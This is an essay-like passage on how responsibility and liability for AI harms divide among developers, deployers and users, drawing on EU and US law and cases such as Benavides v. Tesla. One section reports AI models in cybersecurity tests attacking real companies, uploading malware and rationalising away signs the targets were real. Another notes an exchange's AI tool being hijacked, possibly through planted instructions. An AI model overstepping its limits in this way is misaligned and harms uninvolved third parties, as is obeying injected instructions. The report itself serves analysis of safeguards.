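Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, describe a chain that runs from suppliers of data and computing power through model developers, hosts and adapters to the companies that build applications. An *adapter* changes an existing model for a particular field, often by *fine-tuning*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. One company often fills several of these roles. Roughly, each party's position is as follows:

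| Party | What it knows | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Where the data came from and what is missing | The data, before training |
| Computing supplier | Who rents large amounts of computing power | Whom it rents to |
| Developer | How the model was trained and how it does in tests | The model's behaviour and the terms of its release |
| Host | Who sends requests, and how many | Monitoring, filters and accounts |
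| Adapter | The field it is adapting the model for | Behaviour in that field, including safeguards it may weaken |
| Deployer | Its customers and what they use the product for | Instructions, access to tools, checks, and whether to use AI at all |
| User | Their own situation and how much depends on the answer | What they ask and whether they check |

Knowledge and control are often split between organizations. The developer may know that its model sometimes misplaces decimal points, while the pharmacy knows that many of its customers have small children. The danger is obvious only to someone who knows both. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) calls this a "many-hands problem", because no one sees the whole risk or is responsible for all of it.

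They add that some risks are easier to deal with near the start of the chain. If a developer makes a model less likely to reproduce sensitive training data, that one change applies for everybody, which is more reliable than asking every company that builds on the model to add its own safeguard. The pharmacy, however, is much better placed to make its chatbot ask for the baby's weight.

Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2023), in *What's my role?*, suggest mapping such tasks before an accident. The map can show which tasks nobody has, which two parties both have, and which someone has without having been told. They warn that without this mapping, the person operating the system can become a "liability sink" for other people's decisions.

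### What can a developer foresee?

A company that builds software to assess loan applications knows what the software is for, and often develops it together with the bank. Wang and colleagues argue that the developer of a general-purpose model is in a different position, because many uses of the model are hard or impossible to foresee, and even when a use is predictable, the particular output may not be. Lawmakers and courts are generally reluctant to hold people answerable for what they could not foresee, and nobody holds a telephone maker liable, for example, for a crime that people organised by phone.

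Testing the model before release is of limited help. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual tests measure broad abilities, often with multiple-choice questions, and seldom resemble what people do with a model. A model's performance also changes when someone fine-tunes it or gives it different instructions. A developer could therefore test its model thoroughly and still not know whether the pharmacy's chatbot was safe.

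This is a good argument against giving the developer the whole task, but a less convincing one against giving it any part. As with drivers' errors, it is enough to foresee the kind of mistake, and a developer can know that a great many people will ask about medicines and that some of the answers will be wrong.

Under European rules, developers are already expected to think in terms of classes of harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, developers of the most capable models who sign up must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over the AI, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must test how the model behaves as part of an agent with tools, as well as how it answers single questions. The list does not include harms such as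 a wrong dose of medicine, which ordinary users are far more likely to encounter.

The telephone comparison also fails for many hosted models because their developers often process every message, whereas a telephone maker does not hear the calls. Some developers employ people to look for misuse, and Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a dedicated team that investigates it.

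Scale gives these developers another advantage. If a dangerous error occurs in a share *q* of conversations, independently each time, the chance of at least one case in *n* conversations is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If the error occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a pharmacy with 10,000 conversations a year has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one case in a year. A developer that hosts 100 million conversations for many such customers would have about 1,000 cases. It will find them only if it looks, and its privacy promises may limit how far it can look. But it could notice a pattern that would take the pharmacy years to see.

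The comparison is fairer to developers of open-weight models, who cannot monitor how people use downloaded copies, though they too can foresee kinds of harm before release.

Wang and colleagues think developers should still bear some responsibility. They note that a few large companies supply the models everyone else depends on and keep control of the core components. They recommend that regulators focus on particular uses and examine the whole "risk chain" behind each one. For the pharmacy, that would mean asking who could have stopped the wrong dose at each stage, which would probably produce clearer tasks than asking who designed the AI.

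### What users agree to

AI companies have mostly settled this question differently in their contracts. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT as of November 2025. Pairs of researchers independently answered the same questions about each set of terms, then resolved their disagreements.

All six sets of terms made the user solely responsible for keeping inputs and outputs within the rules. They also made the user liable for both, particularly if someone else complained, and none made the company liable for either. The companies gave no assurance of accuracy and no guidance on controlling the model's outputs, but they could suspend or close the account of anyone who broke the rules.

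Holding users responsible for their inputs is fairly reasonable, since they decide what to type. But outputs also depend on the company's training, its filters and the standing instructions it adds to each conversation. All six companies filter content automatically, and none explains in its terms how the filters work. A user may therefore be held responsible for an output without being able to see or change much of what produced it.

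This is close to the position on Swedish roads before 1997, when the law made road users alone responsible for avoiding accidents. The AI terms are worse in one respect, because AI companies write them, whereas public authorities wrote the Swedish traffic rules. Vision Zero also expects users to obey rules that the designers set, so AI companies are not wrong to have such rules. But the terms lack the other two steps in Vision Zero's chain of responsibility, which are the designers' responsibility for the safety of the whole system and their duty to act when users fail.

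The companies do more than their terms promise, as their filters and investigations show. But this work is voluntary, so users cannot count on it, and some clauses could make prevention harder. Mistral's terms prohibited the "customer" from reporting a serious incident to an authority unless AI law required it. That clause might delay the warning if a customer were the first to notice a dangerous fault.

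Contracts alone do not settle who is responsible. Pandit and colleagues argue that many of these terms may be unfair under EU consumer law, which protects consumers from terms that create a significant imbalance contrary to good faith. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under draft guidelines the European Commission published in May 2026, a company could not avoid the rules for high-risk AI merely by disclaiming high-risk uses if its other materials indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

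### Duties to prevent harm

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, though many of its duties start later. It uses *provider* for both the developer of a model and the company that supplies a finished AI system.

Developers of general-purpose models mainly have to supply information. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to document the model for the authorities and explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Most open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements.

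*Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out further duties for developers of models with *systemic risk*, broadly the most capable ones. They must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The law presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold the European Commission is reviewing.

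The strictest design duty applies to *high-risk* systems, including some used in education and the administration of justice. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires their providers to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

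Deployers also have duties under the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities.

A deployer can also become a provider. Suppose a university buys a general-purpose chatbot intended for writing and research, then uses it to decide which applicants to admit. This use makes the chatbot a high-risk system, so the university takes on the provider's duties. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

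The European Commission's *Article 25* then requires the original provider to share technical documentation and the known ways the system fails, and to give the new provider access for testing. This obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. It is fair for a university to answer for ignoring a clear instruction, but the applicants would then depend on a university that is responsible for the whole task and may have very little of the original provider's knowledge.

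Companies that adapt an existing model are harder to classify. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuning a model does not automatically make a company its provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the AI Act nor the guidelines settle who must ensure that smaller modifications comply, so perhaps nobody updates the documentation. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, was still developing guidelines on responsibility along the AI value chain.

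Three American states regulate large developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require these developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

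| Rule | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models | Document the model and inform those who build on it | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Test, mitigate, report and secure | August 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Reduce risks, by design first | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products |
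| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow instructions, oversee, monitor and report | As for Article 9 |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
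| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

Article 9 comes closest to task responsibility. It puts design ahead of warnings, so a provider could not normally deal with a predictable mistake just by adding a warning. It covers only risks that design or information can reasonably reduce, which resembles the condition that designers must have control. It is more lenient than Vision Zero because it lets the provider stop when the remaining risk is "acceptable".

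Its wording is oddly unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse. One clause requires measures against the risks of intended use, while another requires providers to reduce the risks identified under the whole paragraph, which includes foreseeable misuse. Reading the rule to cover misuse fits its purpose better, because there is little point in estimating a risk that nobody has to reduce.

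Article 55 also imposes a duty to act, but on large-scale risks, not on every wrong dose. Article 53 and the state laws mostly require companies to disclose information. They are more like Euro NCAP's crash-test ratings, or Sweden's reports on fatal crashes, than a duty to rebuild a junction. Disclosure can still lead to prevention, and under the Illinois audits someone other than the developer will check the developer's work.

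The California and New York laws depend on the developer's size, whereas the AI Act depends mainly on the model or its use. Gardhouse and colleagues think using developer size avoids some difficult classification questions but may fail to cover highly capable agents from smaller companies.

### When the designers make the mistake

In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In each, a model had to find hidden information on a fictional target's computers. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests.

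One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows.

No careless member of the public was involved. The people running the tests were professionals, and several of them could have prevented the harm:

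- Anthropic could have checked every route to the internet, monitored the tests as they ran and told the models which targets were off limits. It was also the only party that could train the models to stop.
- Irregular could have sealed the test environment, checked it before each run and chosen a target whose name did not belong to a real company.
- The companies that were attacked could have used stronger passwords, since the models relied on basic techniques. But they had not agreed to take part in a test, so this does not lighten anybody else's task.

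In July Anthropic regarded the incidents as closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. It corrected this view in its September assessment, concluding that the models had also been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Sealing the test environment would have prevented the break-ins but would not have made the models safe to use elsewhere.

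Anthropic wrote in July that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is a sensible attitude for every party. If Anthropic and Irregular had each checked the environment, assuming the other might not have, one of them would probably have found the open connection.

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. It now asks outside testers to verify that the test environment is isolated before every test, confirm that the task can be solved, and run a monitor that ends the exercise if the model strays. It also wants models to be given instructions such as "You should not access the internet" rather than told that they have no access, which may be false. These rules apply Vision Zero's reasoning to designers, who also make predictable mistakes.

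### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI held North Korea responsible. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation had found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of Binance's own AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), argued that the hijacking was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

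The thieves are to blame for the theft, but Binance had the most important task in preventing it. As the deployer, it decided what the tool could access and which actions needed a second approval. Someone will predictably fall for a convincing fake interview, and any AI tool may have a weakness. A company that holds billions of dollars for its customers should design its systems so that deceiving one person or hijacking one tool is not enough to move the money.

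How much the developer of the underlying model could have done depends on how the hijacking worked. If the thieves planted instructions that the model mistook for legitimate ones, the developer should make its models better at resisting this and tell deployers how often they still fail. If the thieves stole an employee's login, no change to the model would have helped much. In either case, the exchange could have limited the damage, and only it knew how much money the thieves could reach.

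### Are governments designers too?

The Swedish definition includes bodies responsible for regulation and surveillance, so it counts governments as designers. Governments sometimes also run AI systems. On 4 August 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. This time, according to Anthropic, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose. The institute therefore had much the same tasks as Irregular, including setting clear limits and monitoring the test closely enough to stop it.

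As regulators, governments decide when other designers must act. The rules for high-risk AI will start in 2027 and 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley notes. Postponing the rules is a design decision, much like postponing a median barrier. Companies may have needed the time, but until the rules apply, a university that lets a chatbot choose its students has no duty under Article 9 to make the system safer.

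Governments also decide how many people will enforce the rules. According to ComplexDiscovery, the AI Office's full enforcement role begins on 2 August 2026. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the office had about 125 staff in late 2025, in six units, only some of which work on enforcement. The experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. METR, a private organisation that tests AI models for a fairly narrow set of risks, has 30 staff. It offers research engineers and similar staff $200,000 to $340,000 a year, while senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000.

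The shortage matters more because the AI Act gives individuals no right to sue under it. If the AI Office and the national authorities do not act, the parent with the wrong dose has to seek a remedy under other laws.

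## How do courts and statutes now divide liability?

The parent whose baby received ten times the right dose could sue the pharmacy, the software firm or the developer of the model. Few laws deal specifically with such claims, so judges mostly apply the rules they already use for cars, ladders and medicines. Those rules have long required manufacturers to plan for careless customers, within limits.

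### The main doctrines

*Negligence* is injuring someone by failing to take reasonable care. The parent would have to show that the developer owed the baby a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. One way to decide how much care was reasonable is Learned Hand's formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the loss it would be expected to prevent.

Under *strict product liability*, the parent must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but need not show that anyone was careless. A defect may affect a single item, like a car that leaves the factory with a loose bolt. A *design defect* makes every item dangerous, and an inadequate warning can also count as a defect. AI cases are mostly about design and warnings, since all customers use much the same model.

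American courts have two tests for a design defect. Florida uses both (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*, 2026). Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without that design.

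Suppose a chatbot's wrong answers cause four serious overdoses a year, with an average loss of $500,000. An automatic check on children's doses would cost $200,000 a year and prevent three of the overdoses. By leaving out the check, the developer would save $200,000 a year but expose families to $1.5 million a year in avoidable harm, so a court could well find the design defective. The result might change if the check also blocked many correct answers that parents needed.

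Florida courts judge a product by what was technically possible when it was made. This matters for AI because a two-year-old model may look carelessly designed beside its successors. Anyone who relies on the risk-utility test has to show that a safer design was available at the time.

Customers who ignore the instructions can still win their case. Under the doctrine of *foreseeable misuse*, makers have to allow for uses they did not intend but could reasonably have expected. People stand on chairs, for example, so a chair should hold a standing adult.

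A *superseding cause* is a later event so independent or unexpected that the earlier party is no longer liable. The doctrine resembles Hart and Honoré's idea that a free and deliberate act breaks the chain of causes. But American courts generally don't treat an act as superseding if the risk of that act is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a decorator who leaves a client's door unlocked can still be liable for a theft, even though the thief freely chose to steal.

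Finally, *comparative fault* divides the loss by percentages. Suppose a man follows a chatbot's advice about his medicine and suffers a $100,000 loss, and a jury puts 60 per cent of the fault on him and 40 per cent on the developer. In California he would receive $40,000. In Florida he would receive nothing, because since 2023 the state has generally denied damages to people who bear more than half the fault for their own injury.

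### From careful drivers to crashworthy cars

By the 1960s, an American carmaker could be liable if a faulty wheel caused a crash, but if the driver caused it, many courts held that the maker was not liable for how poorly the car protected the people inside. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court reasoned that the intended purpose of a car did not include taking part in collisions, even though the maker could foresee them.

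In February 1964, Erling Larsen had a head-on collision in Michigan while driving a borrowed Chevrolet Corvair. The car's steering shaft was a solid rod that began less than three inches ahead of the front tyres, and the impact drove it back towards his head. Larsen claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. General Motors replied that it had no duty to make a car safer in a collision, and the trial judge agreed.

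The appeals court reversed that decision in *Erling David Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (Gibson, 1968). General Motors had conceded that a car must be reasonably safe for its intended use, and Judge Floyd Gibson argued that this use was driving on crowded roads, where collisions were "statistically inevitable". He cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars were at some time in an accident that injured or killed someone. A maker that knew this had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries, whether or not the user was at fault.

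Gibson's reasoning closely resembles the reasoning behind Vision Zero, and it came almost thirty years before Tingvall's answer of "Zero!". He accepted that people would keep crashing and asked what the designer could do about the consequences. He also agreed with General Motors that any such duty had to apply to all manufacturers, so his reasoning extends beyond cars.

The duty is more modest than Vision Zero's, however. Gibson wrote that carmakers were not insurers and did not have to build an accident-proof car. He endorsed a test much like Hand's formula, so a carmaker could leave a deadly risk in place if removing it would cost too much.

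The maker also pays only for the *enhanced injury*, the harm that a reasonable design would have prevented. If the crash caused a loss of *H*, and would have caused a loss of *H*₀ in a reasonably designed car, the maker owes

*H* − *H*₀.

If a driver's injuries cost $800,000 but would have cost $50,000 with a safer steering shaft, the maker is liable for the $750,000 difference. General Motors objected that such sums were hard to calculate, and Gibson replied that juries already made similar divisions in other cases.

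The ruling let Larsen try to prove that the Corvair was defective, but did not decide whether it was. Other courts were slow to agree on the duty. According to Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* (1975), a federal judge predicted in 1972 that Maryland would follow *Larsen*, but a Maryland appeals court then expressly rejected it. In 1974 the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set out both rules in a case about a Volkswagen minibus. It decided for Volkswagen because a vehicle with its passengers so far forward could not protect them as well as an ordinary car, and buyers wanted the extra space. The court that had decided *Evans* abandoned it in 1977, and the duty to build *crashworthy* cars is now well established in American law.

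A manufacturer can meet official standards and still be liable. Congress had passed a car safety law in 1966, and General Motors argued that safety rules should come from that law. But the law stated that complying with a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. Juries could therefore require more than the federal minimum.

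### Dividing the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went past a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

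McGee settled separately with the plaintiffs. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla refused an offer to settle for $60 million and went to trial. In August 2025 the jury held McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett. It awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo as *compensatory damages*, which make up for a loss. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant and deter others.

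| | Benavides Leon's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.0m | $70.0m | $129.0m |
| McGee's share (67%) | $39.5m | $46.9m | $86.4m |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $19.5m | $23.1m | $42.6m |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | | | $200.0m |
| Tesla's total | | | $242.6m |

Tesla's share of the fault for the crash accounts for less than a fifth of what it has to pay. Without the punitive award, and leaving aside its lawyers' fees, Tesla would have paid less by going to trial than by accepting the settlement it refused.

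The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked three features. Geofencing would have kept Autopilot from working on a road like that one, a camera could have checked that the driver was watching, and automatic braking could have responded to hazards outside the car's lane. Tesla (2025) replied in its request for a new trial that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. It stressed that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and that he admitted he would not have crashed if he had paid attention.

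Tesla's reply is strongest on braking. The Chamber's brief adds that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for ones that do not exist, and a following car could run into it. Tesla's reply is weaker on the other two features. Since 2017, General Motors had been selling a car whose driver-assistance system used a camera to watch the driver and worked only on mapped motorways, so the combination was clearly possible, though unusual. It is harder to say whether it would have saved Benavides Leon, since McGee could have bent down for his phone with no assistance system running. The plaintiffs answered that McGee relied on Autopilot to protect him, partly because of how Tesla had marketed it.

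The 33 per cent is not a reliable measure of how much Autopilot contributed, because the jury heard evidence about more than the system's design, including Elon Musk's predictions for self-driving cars and Tesla's handling of the crash data. Tesla argues that this evidence inflamed the jury. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had said did not exist.

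An earlier jury cleared Tesla in a fatal Autopilot case, as Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts. The driver in that case had been drinking, and everyone killed or injured was in the Tesla, whereas Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders. These facts may partly explain the different outcomes, though the designer's task was much the same in both cases.

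Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million and the total to about $170 million. The appeal was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026).

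Opponents of the verdict say it will discourage innovation, because Tesla would have faced no such claim had it never offered Autopilot. This argument has some merit. If a new safety feature prevents many crashes but leads a few drivers to pay less attention, liability for those few can make the feature unprofitable. But exempting companies from that liability would give them no incentive to deal with the inattention their own products encourage. Tesla's lobbyists have also sought relief from the Florida legislature, where a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems died in committee in March 2026.

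### Is a chatbot a product?

American product liability developed around physical goods. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that the Restatement, an influential summary of American law, describes a product mainly as "tangible personal property distributed commercially". If courts treat a chatbot as a service or as speech, an injured user may have to prove negligence or may have no claim.

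*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first prominent test. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had been talking with a chatbot on Character.AI for months. According to slides from George Mason University, the company argued that courts had dismissed similar suits about music, films and video games, that product liability did not apply to a service or to intangible ideas, and that it owed no legal duty.

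In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She treated Character.AI as a product only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas expressed in it. She also declined to decide, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. Tech Justice Law, a campaign group that helped bring the case, overstates the ruling when it says she held that the output is not protected speech. Character Technologies and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so neither a jury nor an appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

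Other judges need not follow it. In 2023 a California judge decided that social media platforms were not products under product liability law, but let young users' negligence claims proceed. A plaintiff who cannot show that a chatbot is a product may likewise still be able to show that its developer was careless. Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what other people post, has also become less of an obstacle. Courts increasingly separate complaints about content from complaints about a platform's own design or its failure to warn, according to Mondaq.

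### "The user misused it"

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. According to the complaint, as summarised by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, he had started using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their argument that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it to stop conversations about self-harm. If that is right, it is good evidence of an alternative design, because the same product already used the technology.

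OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Raine's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm. Its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or bypassing its protections. The company also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

This defence combines several legal questions. If the misuse was unforeseeable, the product may not have been defective. But it would be hard to argue that nobody could foresee teenagers using ChatGPT without permission, or people in distress confiding in it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about improving its safeguards for people in crisis. Carmakers likewise know that drivers break the speed limit, and *Larsen* applies to collisions regardless of who is at fault.

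Even if the harm was foreseeable, the Raines still have to prove causation by showing that a safer design would probably have changed what happened, and OpenAI can argue that other causes were more important. A jury could also assign some fault to the boy, although courts usually hold children to the standard expected of someone their age. The jury could then consider a breach of the terms of use along with the other facts, but it would not be a complete defence.

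In January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered this case and about a dozen others to proceed together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes. The cases were still under way in late May.

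Other suits allege that users were harmed by trusting wrong answers. In July 2026 a Florida pastor alleged that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive blockage in the blood vessels of his lungs, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In October the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over her death, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, as Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports. If the allegations are true, these users were not trying to get round any safeguards, so the misuse defence is much weaker. OpenAI could still point to its warning to check important information. The courts would then have to decide whether a general warning is adequate when the developer has good reason to expect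 people to ignore it.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, also announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

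### When users attack other people

Cases about violence test the doctrine of superseding cause. In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court, both claiming that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026, the federal judge refused to pause the federal case because it centres on the suicide, while the state case centres on the killing, according to Daily Journal (2026).

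The same facts could lead to different results in the two cases. Soelberg's own conduct may reduce or rule out his estate's damages. His mother had done nothing wrong, and her estate's main obstacle is the argument that he alone was the legal cause of her death. Her position is like Benavides Leon's, except that McGee was careless and Soelberg meant to kill. If Soelberg's delusions were so strong that he no longer understood what he was doing, his act was less free and informed than the kind Hart and Honoré had in mind.

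OpenAI relies on foreseeability in its defense against a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

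American law generally does not require people to protect strangers from other people's crimes, but there are exceptions for special relationships. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a psychotherapist who learns that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect that person. A chatbot company is not a therapist, and it may process a threat that no employee reads. But if the company scans conversations for danger, its records will sometimes contain a warning, which makes it harder for the company to argue that it could not have known.

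What the company knew is also central to a case that an anonymous woman brought against OpenAI in April 2026. She says that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to harass and humiliate her while it fed his delusions about her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) pleads negligence, product liability and *negligent entrustment*. Negligent entrustment makes people liable for handing something dangerous to a person they know, or should know, is likely to misuse it, such as lending a car to someone who is drunk. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing in May. That temporary order decided nothing about damages, but it required the company to maintain a preventive measure.

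The entrustment rule would suit hosted models better than open-weight ones, since only a host can notice a threat and close an account. It would also leave most developers free of liability for a first, well-hidden attack. American gun makers are in a similar position. A 2005 statute protects them from most suits over criminal misuse, except when a seller negligently entrusts a gun to a dangerous buyer.

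Criminal courts usually deal only with the user. In *R v Chail* (2023), an English court sentenced a man who had broken into the grounds of a royal castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. A companion chatbot had encouraged him. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that the judge counted this encouragement among the reasons for the crime but did not focus on the chatbot company's liability.

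### The European Union's new directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Most commercial chatbots therefore count as products. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. The directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person would generally have to rely on the older national rules until parliament acts, because a directive does not normally bind private companies directly.

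Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the predictable behaviour of children. The preamble also states that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A developer whose chatbot often gives wrong doses could therefore not rely on a warning alone.

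Software makers can also be liable after the sale for defects caused by an update, the system's continued learning, or the lack of a security update, as long as the product is still under their control. The developer of a hosted model has this control continuously. A developer may escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can limit this defence.

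Proving a defect in a large AI model could be nearly impossible for a family with no access to it. The directive eases this in several ways:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claim looks plausible.
- If the company does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use.
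- Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person need only show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions with its own evidence. The rule about mandatory safety standards gives the AI Act's preventive duties some force in private lawsuits, even though the Act itself creates no right to sue.

Under the directive, a court may reduce or refuse damages if the injured person was partly to blame, but not because someone else also contributed. If a European court had decided *Benavides* under these rules and found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation. On the jury's figures that is $129 million instead of $42.6 million, though European awards are usually much lower and the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages. Tesla could then have tried to recover part of the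 money from McGee, so the company, rather than the victims, would have borne the risk that he couldn't pay.

Under the same rule, if a hacker exploits a security flaw that makes a product defective, the hacker's crime does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The product must still be defective, though, and a model that a swindler uses to write convincing letters is not defective just because it writes well.

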